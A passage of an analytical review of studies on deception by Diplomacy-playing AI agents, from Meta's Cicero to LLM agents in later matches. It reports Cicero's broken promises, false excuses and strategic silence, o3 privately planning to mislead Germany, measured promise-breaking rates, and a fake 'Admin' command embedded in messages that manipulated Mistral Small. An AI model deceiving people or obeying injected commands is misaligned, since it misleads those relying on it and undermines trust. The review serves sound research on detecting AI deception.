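Planned deceit in Park and colleagues' full sense, "planning in advance to build a fake alliance", does not fit the program that Bakhtin and colleagues described. Building a fake alliance means choosing a false message now for the sake of a later move, but Cicero's planner chose one turn's orders and did not plan a series of messages. The value filter came closest to planned deceit because it could favor a misleading message for its effect on the reader, but it evaluated one message at a time. The dialogue model might also have picked up double-dealing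 from the many human conversations it imitated.

If the account of the messages is right, Cicero misled at least one of the two players, and Park and colleagues have good reason to call "it changed its mind" an inadequate description. But they have not shown that Cicero planned to betray England throughout the exchange.

### The other three cases

A change of plan would explain the demilitarised zone case well. Cicero made the agreement first and proposed the attack later, which is the order we would expect if new messages had made an attack more valuable. Because the agreement concerned future turns, it may also never have been part of the planner's orders. Park and colleagues report the proposal to Germany but not whether an attack followed. By their second condition, Cicero broke its commitment if it then entered the zone or attacked England, but only considered breaking it if it did no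 more than talk about doing so.

The Austrian case does include an attack. From its explanation to Russia, Cicero seems to have changed its plan out of fear, which fits how the planner worked. The planner assigned a higher probability to a Russian attack if it would benefit Russia, whatever Russia had promised, and could then favor attacking first.

But Cicero's explanation is poor evidence for this. The dialogue model received a list of orders without the planner's reasons for choosing them, and Bakhtin and colleagues had noticed that it had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complicated set of moves. When a Russian player asked why Austria had stabbed them, the model wrote what a person might write in reply, so the phrase "to be honest" is not evidence of honesty. The explanation could be true only by luck, or because people tend to stab for the same reasons that led the planner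 to choose the move.

The available messages also don't show whether Cicero intended to keep the agreement when it made it. Either way, the attack broke a commitment, as in the imagined example of the Channel promise.

Neither planning nor a change of plan explains the phone call, because Cicero's plans were lists of orders and could not include a girlfriend. The model had learned from conversations in which people explained absences by mentioning their private lives, and it produced a typical excuse. Meta's researchers knew the model did this, but the excuse got past their list of blocked words.

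The statement was still false, and the Russian or English player who read it could not have known that it was a kind of noise. It supported the belief that the opponent was a person, which Meta wanted players to hold during the experiment. The researchers are mainly responsible for that belief because they decided not to identify the program, and the sentence about a phone call contributed much less. Nothing shows that the excuse affected the game, and Park and colleagues claimed only that it may have helped.

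### Does deception need an intention?

Park and colleagues expected objections about what Cicero could intend, so they chose a definition of deception that avoids them. They define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or wishes of its own, as long as it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. They argued that debates over definitions offer little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs and undermine trust anyway.

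This definition is appealing in the North Sea case because England's player plans around a promise that nobody will keep, and suffers the same loss whether the cause is malice, a change of plan or poorly connected software. A regulator or an opponent who can see only the messages and orders can also apply it.

Other writers define deception as intentional. The path-planning paper quotes a definition of it as "the conscious, planned intrusion of an illusion". By that definition, Cicero could not deceive unless it were conscious, which neither side claimed. *The evolution of deception* instead distinguishes agents that merely learn a deceptive policy "and mindlessly apply it" from agents that have deceptive intent and can take part in real deliberation. Cicero is hard to classify this way because its planner deliberated about orders, comparing alternatives and other players' likely responses,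 but did not write or choose the words of its messages.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* takes a more technical approach, separating agents that learn by trial and error to hide information from agents that work out how to influence another's reasoning. It puts Cicero in the first group, as a program that hid information without an explicit model of its opponents. That does not match Cicero's design very well. The planner explicitly predicted every opponent's orders, and the value filter estimated how a message would change them. The researchers also built a filter to withhold Cicero's attacks, so Cicero did not learn to do this by trial and error.

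The filter estimated what England would do after reading a message, but this modelling was limited because it assumed that England could not work out France's specific plan. A good human liar also considers what England will infer from France sending the message at all. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, a researcher at the University of Southern California, said that Cicero knows good moves but "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous", a sharp contrast with Park's description of it as a "master of deception".

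Park's general account of how deception arises also fits Cicero badly. He told Courthouse News that AI systems usually deceive because deception was the best way to do well at the training task. Cicero's training never rewarded it for misleading anyone in conversation. The dialogue model learned to predict people's messages, and the self-play that improved the planner contained no messages. Cicero gave false assurances because it imitated people, and it readily abandoned promises because its planner penalized that only slightly.

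Park and colleagues also credited Meta with training Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the human games. Meta's researchers applied that restriction to the labelling model, but the dialogue model also learned from lying players' messages. Meta's measures against dishonesty were therefore somewhat narrower than its critics assumed when they wrote that Cicero had learned to deceive despite them.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the two conditions for an honest commitment. Meta's claim concerned the first, that a message should match Cicero's plan when it is sent. Under Lewis's description, a promise that Cicero means and then drops is not an intentional stab. Park and colleagues also required Cicero to keep its promises, and a program with no term for keeping its word would break them whenever a better offer came along. Players would probably agree with Park and colleagues about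 the meaning of "honest", since an ally whose promises last until the next message is hard to rely on. But they would not think worse of a human opponent who played this way, because the rules make every agreement non-binding. The complaint is mainly about how Meta described the program.

Park and colleagues' own definition also requires a systematic pattern, which four examples cannot establish. They searched the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league for dishonest ones and reported striking cases, but they did not count how many promises it made or kept, or compare it with the people it played against. Their remark that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many centres as the next player, is weak for similar reasons. Cicero might have won by a similar margin through better planning, which also gave it a large advantage in simulated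 matches.

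## 2024 and 2025: counting Cicero's broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, presented at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues provided the missing count of broken promises. They ran new games with Meta's released version of Cicero and concluded that people were more deceptive and more persuasive than the program.

### Turning messages into orders

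To count broken promises, the researchers first had to work out what each message promised. They used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that represents a sentence as a diagram of who does what to whom. Annotators wrote diagrams by hand for 8,878 utterances from earlier human games. They left 4,412 of the diagrams empty, because remarks such as "Lemme think about your idea" commit nobody to an order. Another 3,868 lacked some detail, often the unit or its location, because players can see the map and don't write what it shows.

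The researchers then trained a language model to write the diagrams. They scored it with SMATCH, which measures how closely two diagrams overlap, with 100 for a perfect match. A parser trained only on general English scored 22.8, and training on the Diplomacy examples raised this to 61.9. Adding each message's sender and recipient, and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names, raised it to 66.6. About a third of the content still failed to match, and those errors carried over into the counts.

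### Two formal measures

Let m be an order that player i has told player j it will give, and let Fᵢ be the set of orders that player i finally submits. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as saying it. The commitment is broken if

m ∉ Fᵢ.

Persuasion also depends on what the recipient planned before anyone talked. Suppose player i suggests the order m to player j, who had planned the orders Pⱼ and submits Fⱼ. Player i has persuaded player j if

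m ∈ Fⱼ and m ∉ Pⱼ.

In Wongkamjan and colleagues' main example, England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden and offers to support the move, and Germany agrees. The outcome depends on what Germany planned for the fleet before the conversation and what the fleet does at the end.

| Germany's plan before talking | Germany's final order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the North Sea | Move to Sweden | England persuaded Germany |
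| Move to Sweden | Move to Sweden | Neither |
| Move to Sweden | Attack Norway, an English province | Germany broke a commitment |
| Move to Sweden | Move to Denmark, to defend against France | Germany broke a commitment |

In the last row, Germany may have changed its mind without telling England. The researchers still count this as a broken promise, because England may have used a unit to support a move that never happened.

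To record players' plans, the researchers asked people to enter their intended orders before each round of negotiation. For Cicero, they logged the intents that its dialogue model received.

### Cicero among its own copies

Before inviting people to play, the researchers ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could talk and the other four only submitted orders. In 60 games, the talkers used ordinary English. In another 60, only messages the parser recognised as being about game actions got through. In the remaining 60, the researchers replaced each message with a random one from old human games, matched only for the two powers and the game year.

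They then estimated how much each power and each kind of message added to the final number of supply centres. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best kind of message, which was restricted to game actions, added 0.2 more centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9).

This result agrees with Meta's 2022 simulated matches, in which removing the intents made no difference against other Ciceros. Talk could still be valuable. An average player holds about 4.9 centres, so a gain near the top of the interval would be substantial. The recipients were also Ciceros, and people might react differently to a neighbour who sent random messages.

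### Two dozen games with people

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league, and a game took about three hours. Over 24 games, people filled 69 places and Cicero filled 99. The human players' time totaled more than 200 hours.

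Unlike Meta, Wongkamjan and colleagues told the players beforehand that a program was taking part. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held most of the places, so together they would have won about 14 games even if the program had been no better than the people. Comparing the results of people and Cicero when playing the same power is more informative.

| Power | Average final centres, people | Average final centres, Cicero |
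|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better with every power, though only barely with Italy. The samples are small; people played England only five times. These results reduce the worry that Cicero's league score depended on secrecy and very short turns.

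Players also guessed which of their opponents were programs. The researchers measured the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of programs that players found. The score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and people who had encountered Cicero before did better than newcomers. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist.

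The final score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because in a game with three people and four Ciceros, a player who called every opponent a program would score 0.80. In the researchers' survey, only 12 of 42 responses agreed with "I am able to identify all AIs." The rise during the game suggests that people picked up some clues, but many were still unsure.

### Who broke more promises

The parser's diagrams and the submitted orders gave these results for the 24 games.

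| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Per message, people broke commitments about twice as often as Cicero, but much of the difference comes from how much Cicero writes. Each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages a game, and each person about 107. The detector found almost the same number of broken commitments per game, 1.3 for each copy and 1.4 for each person. Most messages contain no promises, so a player who writes more gets a lower rate without being any more reliable. Dividing by the number of promises would be fairer.

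Experts checked 4,792 messages and judged 28 deceptive. The detector flagged 20 of those 28, along with 19 others. Its precision (the share of flagged messages that experts judged deceptive) was therefore 0.51, and its recall (the share of deceptive messages it flagged) was 0.71.

The parser caused some false alarms. Italy told Turkey that it would retreat from Serbia to Budapest if an attack dislodged its unit. The parser turned this into a promise to move to Serbia, which Italy then appeared to break. It also sometimes extracted moves that nobody had mentioned from short replies such as "Sure". Most of the promises that the detector missed, such as Italy's agreement to ally with Turkey against Austria, named no order. The detector also looked back only one message, so it missed plans that players worked out over a long conversation.

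These errors probably don't reverse the comparison. If false alarms were spread evenly over all messages, about 28 of Cicero's 53 broken commitments to people would be mistakes, as would about 21 of people's 63 broken commitments to Cicero, leaving 25 for Cicero and 42 for people. But the researchers gave one set of error figures for people and Cicero together, and the parser may be more accurate for one than the other. The safest reading is that Cicero broke its commitments no more often than people did, and perhaps less often.

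### Deliberate lies and suspected ones

People also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided both numbers by all the messages people sent, giving 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as to each other. The researchers thought players lied to Cicero more because they believed it didn't hold grudges, a weakness a forum commenter had predicted in 2022.

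The players suspected Cicero more than it deserved. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They were also bad at spotting real lies, identifying only five in the 2,276 messages that people sent each other. Some of their suspicion may reflect confusion. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage," and said it didn't reflect what Cicero was doing. This is consistent with the low count of broken commitments, because a vague or irrelevant message doesn't commit Cicero to anything.

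The players' own labels and the count of broken commitments measure different things. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent and found 16 lies, only three of which the senders had marked as lies. People, like Cicero, changed their plans after making sincere promises. In one case, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear, and France agreed, marked its reply as true, and then moved into Burgundy.

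### Persuading people

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in around 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people twice as often as Cicero did. The detector was more reliable for persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

This is good evidence that Cicero was less persuasive in these games, though two things may exaggerate the gap. People knew that some of their opponents were programs and may have been unwilling to follow the programs' suggestions. Cicero also tends to ask other players for orders that its planner already rates as likely. If a player was already planning to give those orders, the request doesn't count as persuasion, even if it helped the two coordinate.

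### An expert liar with a low rate

Park and colleagues called Cicero "an expert liar" after searching for dishonest messages, while Wongkamjan and colleagues counted every message they could parse, so the evidence for both findings can be accurate. After allowing for the detector's errors, each Cicero broke roughly one commitment per game in these games. If it behaved the same way in Meta's league, it would have broken about 40 commitments over the 40 games. A search could easily turn up several bad cases, even though more than 99% of messages broke no promise.

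The count is much better evidence than the selected cases for comparing Cicero with people, but it doesn't fully justify Meta's phrase "largely honest". Most messages promise nothing, so Cicero could have broken a large share of its promises and still have a per-message rate below 1%. The count also mixes sincere promises that Cicero dropped with ones that were false when it made them. The researchers' logs of Cicero's intents could in principle separate the two, but the researchers used them to measure persuasion.

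### Offers too good to be true

The group's next paper, *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used Cicero's value function to look for lies by human players. Its method, CTRL-D, searched for proposals that would tempt one player and leave them vulnerable to the other.

Suppose a proposer P asks a recipient R to give the orders r̂ and promises to give the orders p̂ in return. Let r be what R would otherwise do and p what P might do instead of keeping the promise. With u for each player's expected final score, the method calculates three numbers:

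- Bait = u_R(r̂, p̂) − u_R(r, p̂), which is what R gains by accepting if P is honest;
- Switch = u_R(r̂, p̂) − u_R(r̂, p), which is what R loses if P breaks the promise;
- Edge = u_P(r̂, p) − u_P(r, p), which is what P gains from R's acceptance if P planned to cheat.

For example, Austria might ask Italy to move its army from Venice to Tyrolia, promising support from Trieste. Italy had planned to hold Venice, and Austria could attack Venice instead of supporting the move.

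| Italy | Austria | Italy's expected score | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Tyrolia | Supports the move | 19% | 18% |
| Holds Venice | Orders the support anyway | 15% | 16% |
| Moves to Tyrolia | Attacks Venice | 9% | 24% |
| Holds Venice | Attacks Venice | 14% | 17% |

The offer looks attractive to Italy (a bait of 4 points), but accepting it leaves Venice empty (a switch of 10), and Austria would profit by moving in (an edge of 7). All three values are positive, so Italy has reason to be careful.

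The researchers trained a small neural network to combine these numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording. The training examples came from a dataset that Denis Peskov and colleagues published in 2020, covering twelve human games in which players had labelled their own lies. Lies made up 842 of its 17,289 messages.

They tested the network on 1,000 other messages from these games, including 80 lies. They compared it with an older neural network from the 2020 study and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta. In one test, they gave Llama the position, the message and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender, then asked whether the message was deceptive. In the other, they had Llama compare the message with each predicted order and flagged the message if at least as many orders conflicted with it as agreed.

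| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparison with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Older neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |

When asked directly, Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages as lies. Its precision was barely better than the 0.08 expected from random guessing, since lies made up 8% of the test set. It relied too heavily on Cicero's predicted orders and treated any departure from them as suspicious, although a Diplomacy player usually has several sensible options.

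The new detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%, which is still far above that of the alternatives. But Wongkamjan and colleagues had set out to maximise recall, and there the detector did poorly, missing 61 of the 80 lies. The parser had found no proposal to evaluate in 41 of those, which were lies about friendship, false excuses and others that named no move.

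In the method's one false alarm, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move and kept its word, even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. In general, the method's value function can estimate how tempting a betrayal is, but it receives no messages and cannot tell which players will resist the temptation.

The researchers also ran the detectors on Meta's collection of about 40,000 games, which has no lie labels, and had people check the flagged messages against the orders that followed. The detector flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727, and the Llama comparison flagged 6.6% with a precision of 0.282. Direct judgment flagged 41.3%, too many to check. Because the reviewers compared promises with orders, some of the messages they counted as correctly flagged may again reflect honest changes of plan. The researchers have not yet tested whether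 warnings from the detector help people during a game.

### Silence and excuses

Both methods need a message that mentions an order, and Cicero could mislead people without sending one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. He recalled that Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans. When it had decided to attack a player or do something that would annoy them, it often stopped writing to them, because the filters rejected every message that would have revealed the plan.

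In the next turn Cicero quite often apologised, writing that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thought it had picked this up from human games, where people often give this excuse after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well the first time. Players often forgave the move and kept cooperating, and by then Cicero had a better position.

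The count of broken commitments would include neither the silence nor the apology, because neither promises an order. The apology was still false, since Cicero replanned after every message it received. Zijlstra gave no figures for how often this happened. His description also differs slightly from Meta's supplement. There, the value filter always leaves some messages to choose from, so if Cicero fell completely silent, other filters must have rejected those messages.

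Cicero gave similar advice in another experiment. For *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had Cicero suggest moves and messages to people in twelve games. Other copies of Cicero played in these games and won eight of them. In one game, a person playing Italy took Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. Cicero suggested replies that feigned ignorance and shifted the blame. The player ignored them, asked Turkey for support and kept Warsaw. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested sets of moves but only 6.3% of the suggested messages. Gu and colleagues also noticed that when a player wanted an alliance, Cicero sometimes recommended attacking the prospective ally.

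Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, gave more weight to what Cicero withheld. They proposed four risk levels for research on deceptive programs, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and placed Cicero at the second. They were concerned that Cicero combined friendly conversation with a filter that removes signs of a planned attack. They argued that someone could apply the same method to any text conversation, although the Diplomacy program would need substantial rebuilding first.

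## 2024 to 2026: Diplomacy agents built on general language models

Cicero's language model wrote its messages, and a planner that Meta had built for Diplomacy chose its moves. General language models have since become much better at solving problems, and from 2024 several groups used them to play the game with fewer specialized components. The evidence so far suggests that a general model still needs a lot of help choosing moves, though not necessarily from a planner that runs every turn.

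In *Richelieu* (2024), Guan, Kong and colleagues used a fixed series of prompts to lead GPT-4 through each turn. Xu, Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, training it further on one task, in *DipLLM* (2025). In June 2025, the publication Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a series of matches in which Alex Duffy set 18 unmodified models against each other. Duffy also worked with researchers on a harness, software that describes the board to any language model and collects its orders. They presented it in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025).

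| Agent or test | Language model | Training on Diplomacy | Variant | Opponents | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richelieu | GPT-4 (size unpublished) and three others | Notes from self-play, no human games | Both | Programs, including Cicero | Typically 1,000 per test |
| DipLLM | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Up to 500 games generated by DipNet | No-press | Programs, including Cicero | Not given |
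| AI Diplomacy | 18 models | None | Full-press | Each other | 15 by one count |
| Democratizing Diplomacy | 12 billion parameters upwards | None | Mostly full-press | Six copies of a model with 24 billion parameters | 20 per model |

### What a general model does without help

A general model given little more than the rules and the position plays very badly. Guan and colleagues put three copies of plain GPT-4 in games with four Ciceros. Each copy won 0.4% of its games and lost 94.6%, counting a loss whenever it was eliminated or another player won outright. In games without messages, Xu and colleagues had Llama 3, without further training, choose all its orders at once against six copies of DipNet, a 2019 program trained to imitate human players. Llama 3 scored 0.2%.

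In tests by Duffy and colleagues, some of the models' problems were basic. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, although the prompt listed legal moves, and many of the smaller models told their units to hold more than half the time. Cicero avoided both problems because its planner produced only legal orders and compared their consequences.

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 help in stages. They had it write down which players were friends or enemies, then set itself a sub-goal such as containing a strong rival. Before each message, it worked through a checklist that included whether the other player was lying and whether to deceive that player. It also looked up similar turns in a store of past games. Finally, the researchers filled this store through self-play, which added notes for the model to consult but did not change its parameters.

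| Help given to GPT-4, each row adding to the last | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Judging friends and enemies | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Setting sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Negotiation checklist | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Looking up similar turns | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Notes from self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

The sub-goals increased wins the most. The negotiation checklist added only half a point to wins, though it reduced losses by eight points. Making the additions in a different order might have changed how much each appeared to contribute.

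The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model plays. Duffy and colleagues rewrote theirs to push models into attacking, with warnings such as "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn." Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, won nine of ten games as France with the most aggressive version, up from three of ten before. People who knew the game wrote that advice, so the models received some Diplomacy expertise without being trained on it.

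### One decision per unit

Xu and colleagues instead help the model through training. Their system, DipLLM, turns the board into text and asks the model for one unit's order at a time. In their example, Turkey has an army in Bulgaria and fleets in the Aegean, the Black Sea and the Ionian Sea. When DipLLM reaches the Ionian fleet, the prompt already contains the other three orders, two of which support that fleet's move to Greece. That makes the move the obvious choice among the six candidate orders the model is given.

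Four units with 26 possible orders each can be ordered in about 457,000 combinations. DipLLM decides one unit at a time, so it chooses among 26 options four times. DipNet also chose its orders one after another, so the newer part of DipLLM is the target it learns to match.

The target comes from piKL, the planning method that trades expected score against distance from the anchor policy. Let a = (a₁, …, a_D) be a full set of orders for D units. Each set has a value

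V(a) = Q(a) + β log τ(a),

where Q(a) is the planner's estimate of what the orders will earn, τ(a) is their probability under the anchor policy, and β sets the weight of human habit. The planner's policy gives each set a probability proportional to exp(V(a)). Since the formula has no divisor like piKL's λ, the scale on which Q is measured determines how strongly the policy favours good orders.

To split this into decisions for single units, let W(a₁, …, a_d) be the sum of exp(V) over every full set that begins with those d orders. The target probability for the next unit's order is then

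W(a₁, …, a_d) / W(a₁, …, a_{d−1}).

When we multiply these fractions for all the units, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving exp(V(a)) divided by the sum over all sets. This is the planner's original probability, so in principle splitting the decision doesn't change the probabilities.

Suppose France has armies in Marseilles and Gascony and is considering an attack on Burgundy. The weights below are invented.

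| Marseilles | Gascony | exp(V) | Target | Each army deciding separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Supports the attack | 6 | 60% | 49% |
| Attacks | Holds | 1 | 10% | 21% |
| Holds | Supports the attack | 1 | 10% | 21% |
| Holds | Holds | 2 | 20% | 9% |

Marseilles decides first and attacks with probability (6 + 1)/10, or 70%. If it attacks, Gascony supports it with probability 6/7, so a supported attack happens 60% of the time. If Gascony decided without knowing Marseilles's order, it would support an attack 70% of the time regardless, and the two armies' orders would be mismatched in 42% of cases instead of 20%.

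For training data, Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games and ran a 256-round piKL search on the positions, with DipNet as the anchor. DipNet had learned from human games, so human habits reached DipLLM at second hand. Training then maximised, over the recorded orders,

Σ exp(V(a)) log p(a_d | position, a₁, …, a_{d−1}),

where p is the language model's probability for the order. This is ordinary imitation, except that orders from more valuable sets count for more.

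The formula uses exp(V(a)) where the exact target calls for W, because adding up every possible continuation would take too long. For Marseilles's attack, that means a weight of 6 instead of 7. The approximation is good when one continuation is much better than the others. There is also some double counting if the recorded orders came from the planner's own policy, as the paper's description suggests, because good orders would appear more often in the data and also receive more weight. A model that fitted the data perfectly would then choose the supported attack 86% of the time instead of 60%, which might help it win.

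DipLLM needed both fine-tuning and unit-by-unit decisions to play well. Against six DipNets, it scored 0.8% with fine-tuning alone, 9.9% with unit-by-unit decisions alone, and 29.4% with both. After training on only 100 games, it had overtaken a DipNet that received further training on the same games.

DipLLM can therefore play without a planner, but only because it learned from good answers that a planner had already computed. The method's proof, like piKL's, covers only two-player games.

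### Wins over Cicero

Xu and colleagues put DipLLM in a pool with four older programs, none of which searched during play. DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Cicero loses much of its strength without search. Its 2.7 billion parameters belong to its dialogue model, which is not used in games without messages, so comparing that figure with DipLLM's 8 billion does not compare the networks that chose the moves.

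Xu and colleagues also let Cicero search and report that DipLLM still won more than 14.3% of games. In their appendix, however, DipLLM without search won 13.1% of games and scored 16.7% of the points. The score is the better guide, because two equal programs would each win less than 14.3% of games if some games had no winner. The table's caption names Cicero as the opponent. One sentence in the appendix names DipNet instead, but Cicero fits better with DipLLM's 29.4% against DipNet. With a short search of its own, DipLLM scored 20.2%.

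By these results, DipLLM is about as good as Cicero at silent play, and perhaps somewhat better. The precision of the results is doubtful, because the paper reports standard errors as small as 0.1 points but not the number of games played. If scores vary as much as in Meta's simulations, an ordinary standard error that small would take tens of thousands of games. The claim that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data is also rough, since Xu and colleagues estimated the amount of Cicero's data from the number of graphics processors Meta used.

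Richelieu is the closer comparison, because its copies also negotiated with Cicero in English. Guan and colleagues tried two line-ups. The table gives the average for one copy of each program. A copy "led a draw" if it held the most centres when nobody won.

| Line-up | Program | Won | Led a draw | Finished first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Richelieus, three Ciceros | Richelieu | 6.8% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
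| | Cicero | 6.0% | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| Three Richelieus, four Ciceros | Richelieu | 6.7% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| | Cicero | 6.1% | 7.0% | 13.1% |

If each line-up played 1,000 games, the difference in outright wins is small enough to be luck. The difference in first places is less likely to be luck, so Richelieu probably had a slight advantage.

Cicero may also have been at a disadvantage against these opponents, because it learned to predict people from what people wrote, and the messages it now received came from GPT-4. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, gave language models situations from human games and found that they used a different mix of tactics from the human players. A small lead over Cicero in games among programs is weak evidence of which of the two would do better with human players.

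### Whether bigger models play better

The harness makes it possible to test many models under the same conditions. Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral-Small, with three rounds of messages per turn and a limit at 1925. The score was

years survived (up to 25) + supply centres + years left, if the model won.

France would score 28 if it survived to the end with its three starting centres, and 53 if it won with 18 centres in 1915. The results are for o3, an OpenAI model that came first, and for models whose names state their size.

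| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Unpublished | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, and the two Qwen3 models give the fairest comparison because they belong to one family. But Llama 3.3 scored higher than a Qwen3 model more than three times its size. The smallest model could finish a game but gained very little ground.

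Duffy and colleagues suggest that strategic ability may level off at fairly small model sizes, because scores differ less between models than on other language tests. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation, since any model that stays alive until 1925 gets 25 points, which narrows the differences.

Specialised training made more difference than model size. In silent games against general models, DipLLM scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the store of notes from self-play made more difference than the choice between GPT-4 and Llama 3. Before self-play, GPT-4's win rate was 1.5 points below Cicero's and Llama 3's was 2.3 points below. Afterwards, GPT-4 was 0.7 points ahead of Cicero and Llama 3 was about level with it.

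Duffy and colleagues also ran the two strongest models, o3 and Kimi K2, without conversation. In these no-press games o3 led by 3.1 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but with conversation it led by only 0.65. They suggested that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it reluctant to attack them. Chance may also explain the smaller lead, since the main test had 20 games per model.

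### Promises between programs

The matches at Every became known for their betrayals. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* reported 15 games, of which o3 won most and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won one. With seven players per game, the 18 models averaged about six places each, which is too few to rank them.

In one game, o3 persuaded Anthropic's Claude to abandon an alliance with Gemini by suggesting that a four-way draw was possible, then eliminated Claude and won. In another, o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". The diary is much better evidence of planned deceit than a transcript of friendly messages followed by an attack. No such evidence could exist for Cicero, because its plans were only lists of orders.

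However, the set-up may encourage such entries. After each negotiation, the harness that Duffy and colleagues published prompts the model to record the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". This reminds the model every turn that it can break its word, even if it would not otherwise have considered doing so.

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models broke promises, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and sorted them by type, and another judged from the next orders whether France had kept them. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two in between.

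| Model | Support a unit | Attack together | Stay neutral | Defend or not attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 59.8% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 | 74.4% | 62.3% | 25.3% | 34.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.8% | 61.6% | 29.9% | 49.3% |
| Mistral Small | 76.0% | 78.1% | 23.2% | 28.7% |

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern shows that the models understood the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, and so kept the easy ones and broke those that limited them. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. Staying neutral only requires leaving a neighbour alone, but a support order must name another unit's move exactly. The harness's prompt did not list supports for other players' units, so the models had to work them out themselves. A model could sincerely promise support and then write an order that the game rejected or that had no effect.

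The judging adds some uncertainty. Three versions of the judge agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, but all three were GPT-4o, and their agreement does not show that a person would judge the messages the same way.

These rates cannot be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all its messages to people rather than of its promises. No study has used the same count for both Cicero and a newer model, so it is unknown whether the newer models are less reliable.

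Messages alone can also sway these models. In another experiment, Turkey had to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral Small. Lying improved a player's attitude toward Turkey 11% of the time, while a fake "Admin" command to obey, placed inside the message, worked 31% of the time. Russia's thank-you message similarly fooled Cicero's imitation model, but Mistral Small had no planner to correct the mistake.

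### No new test against people

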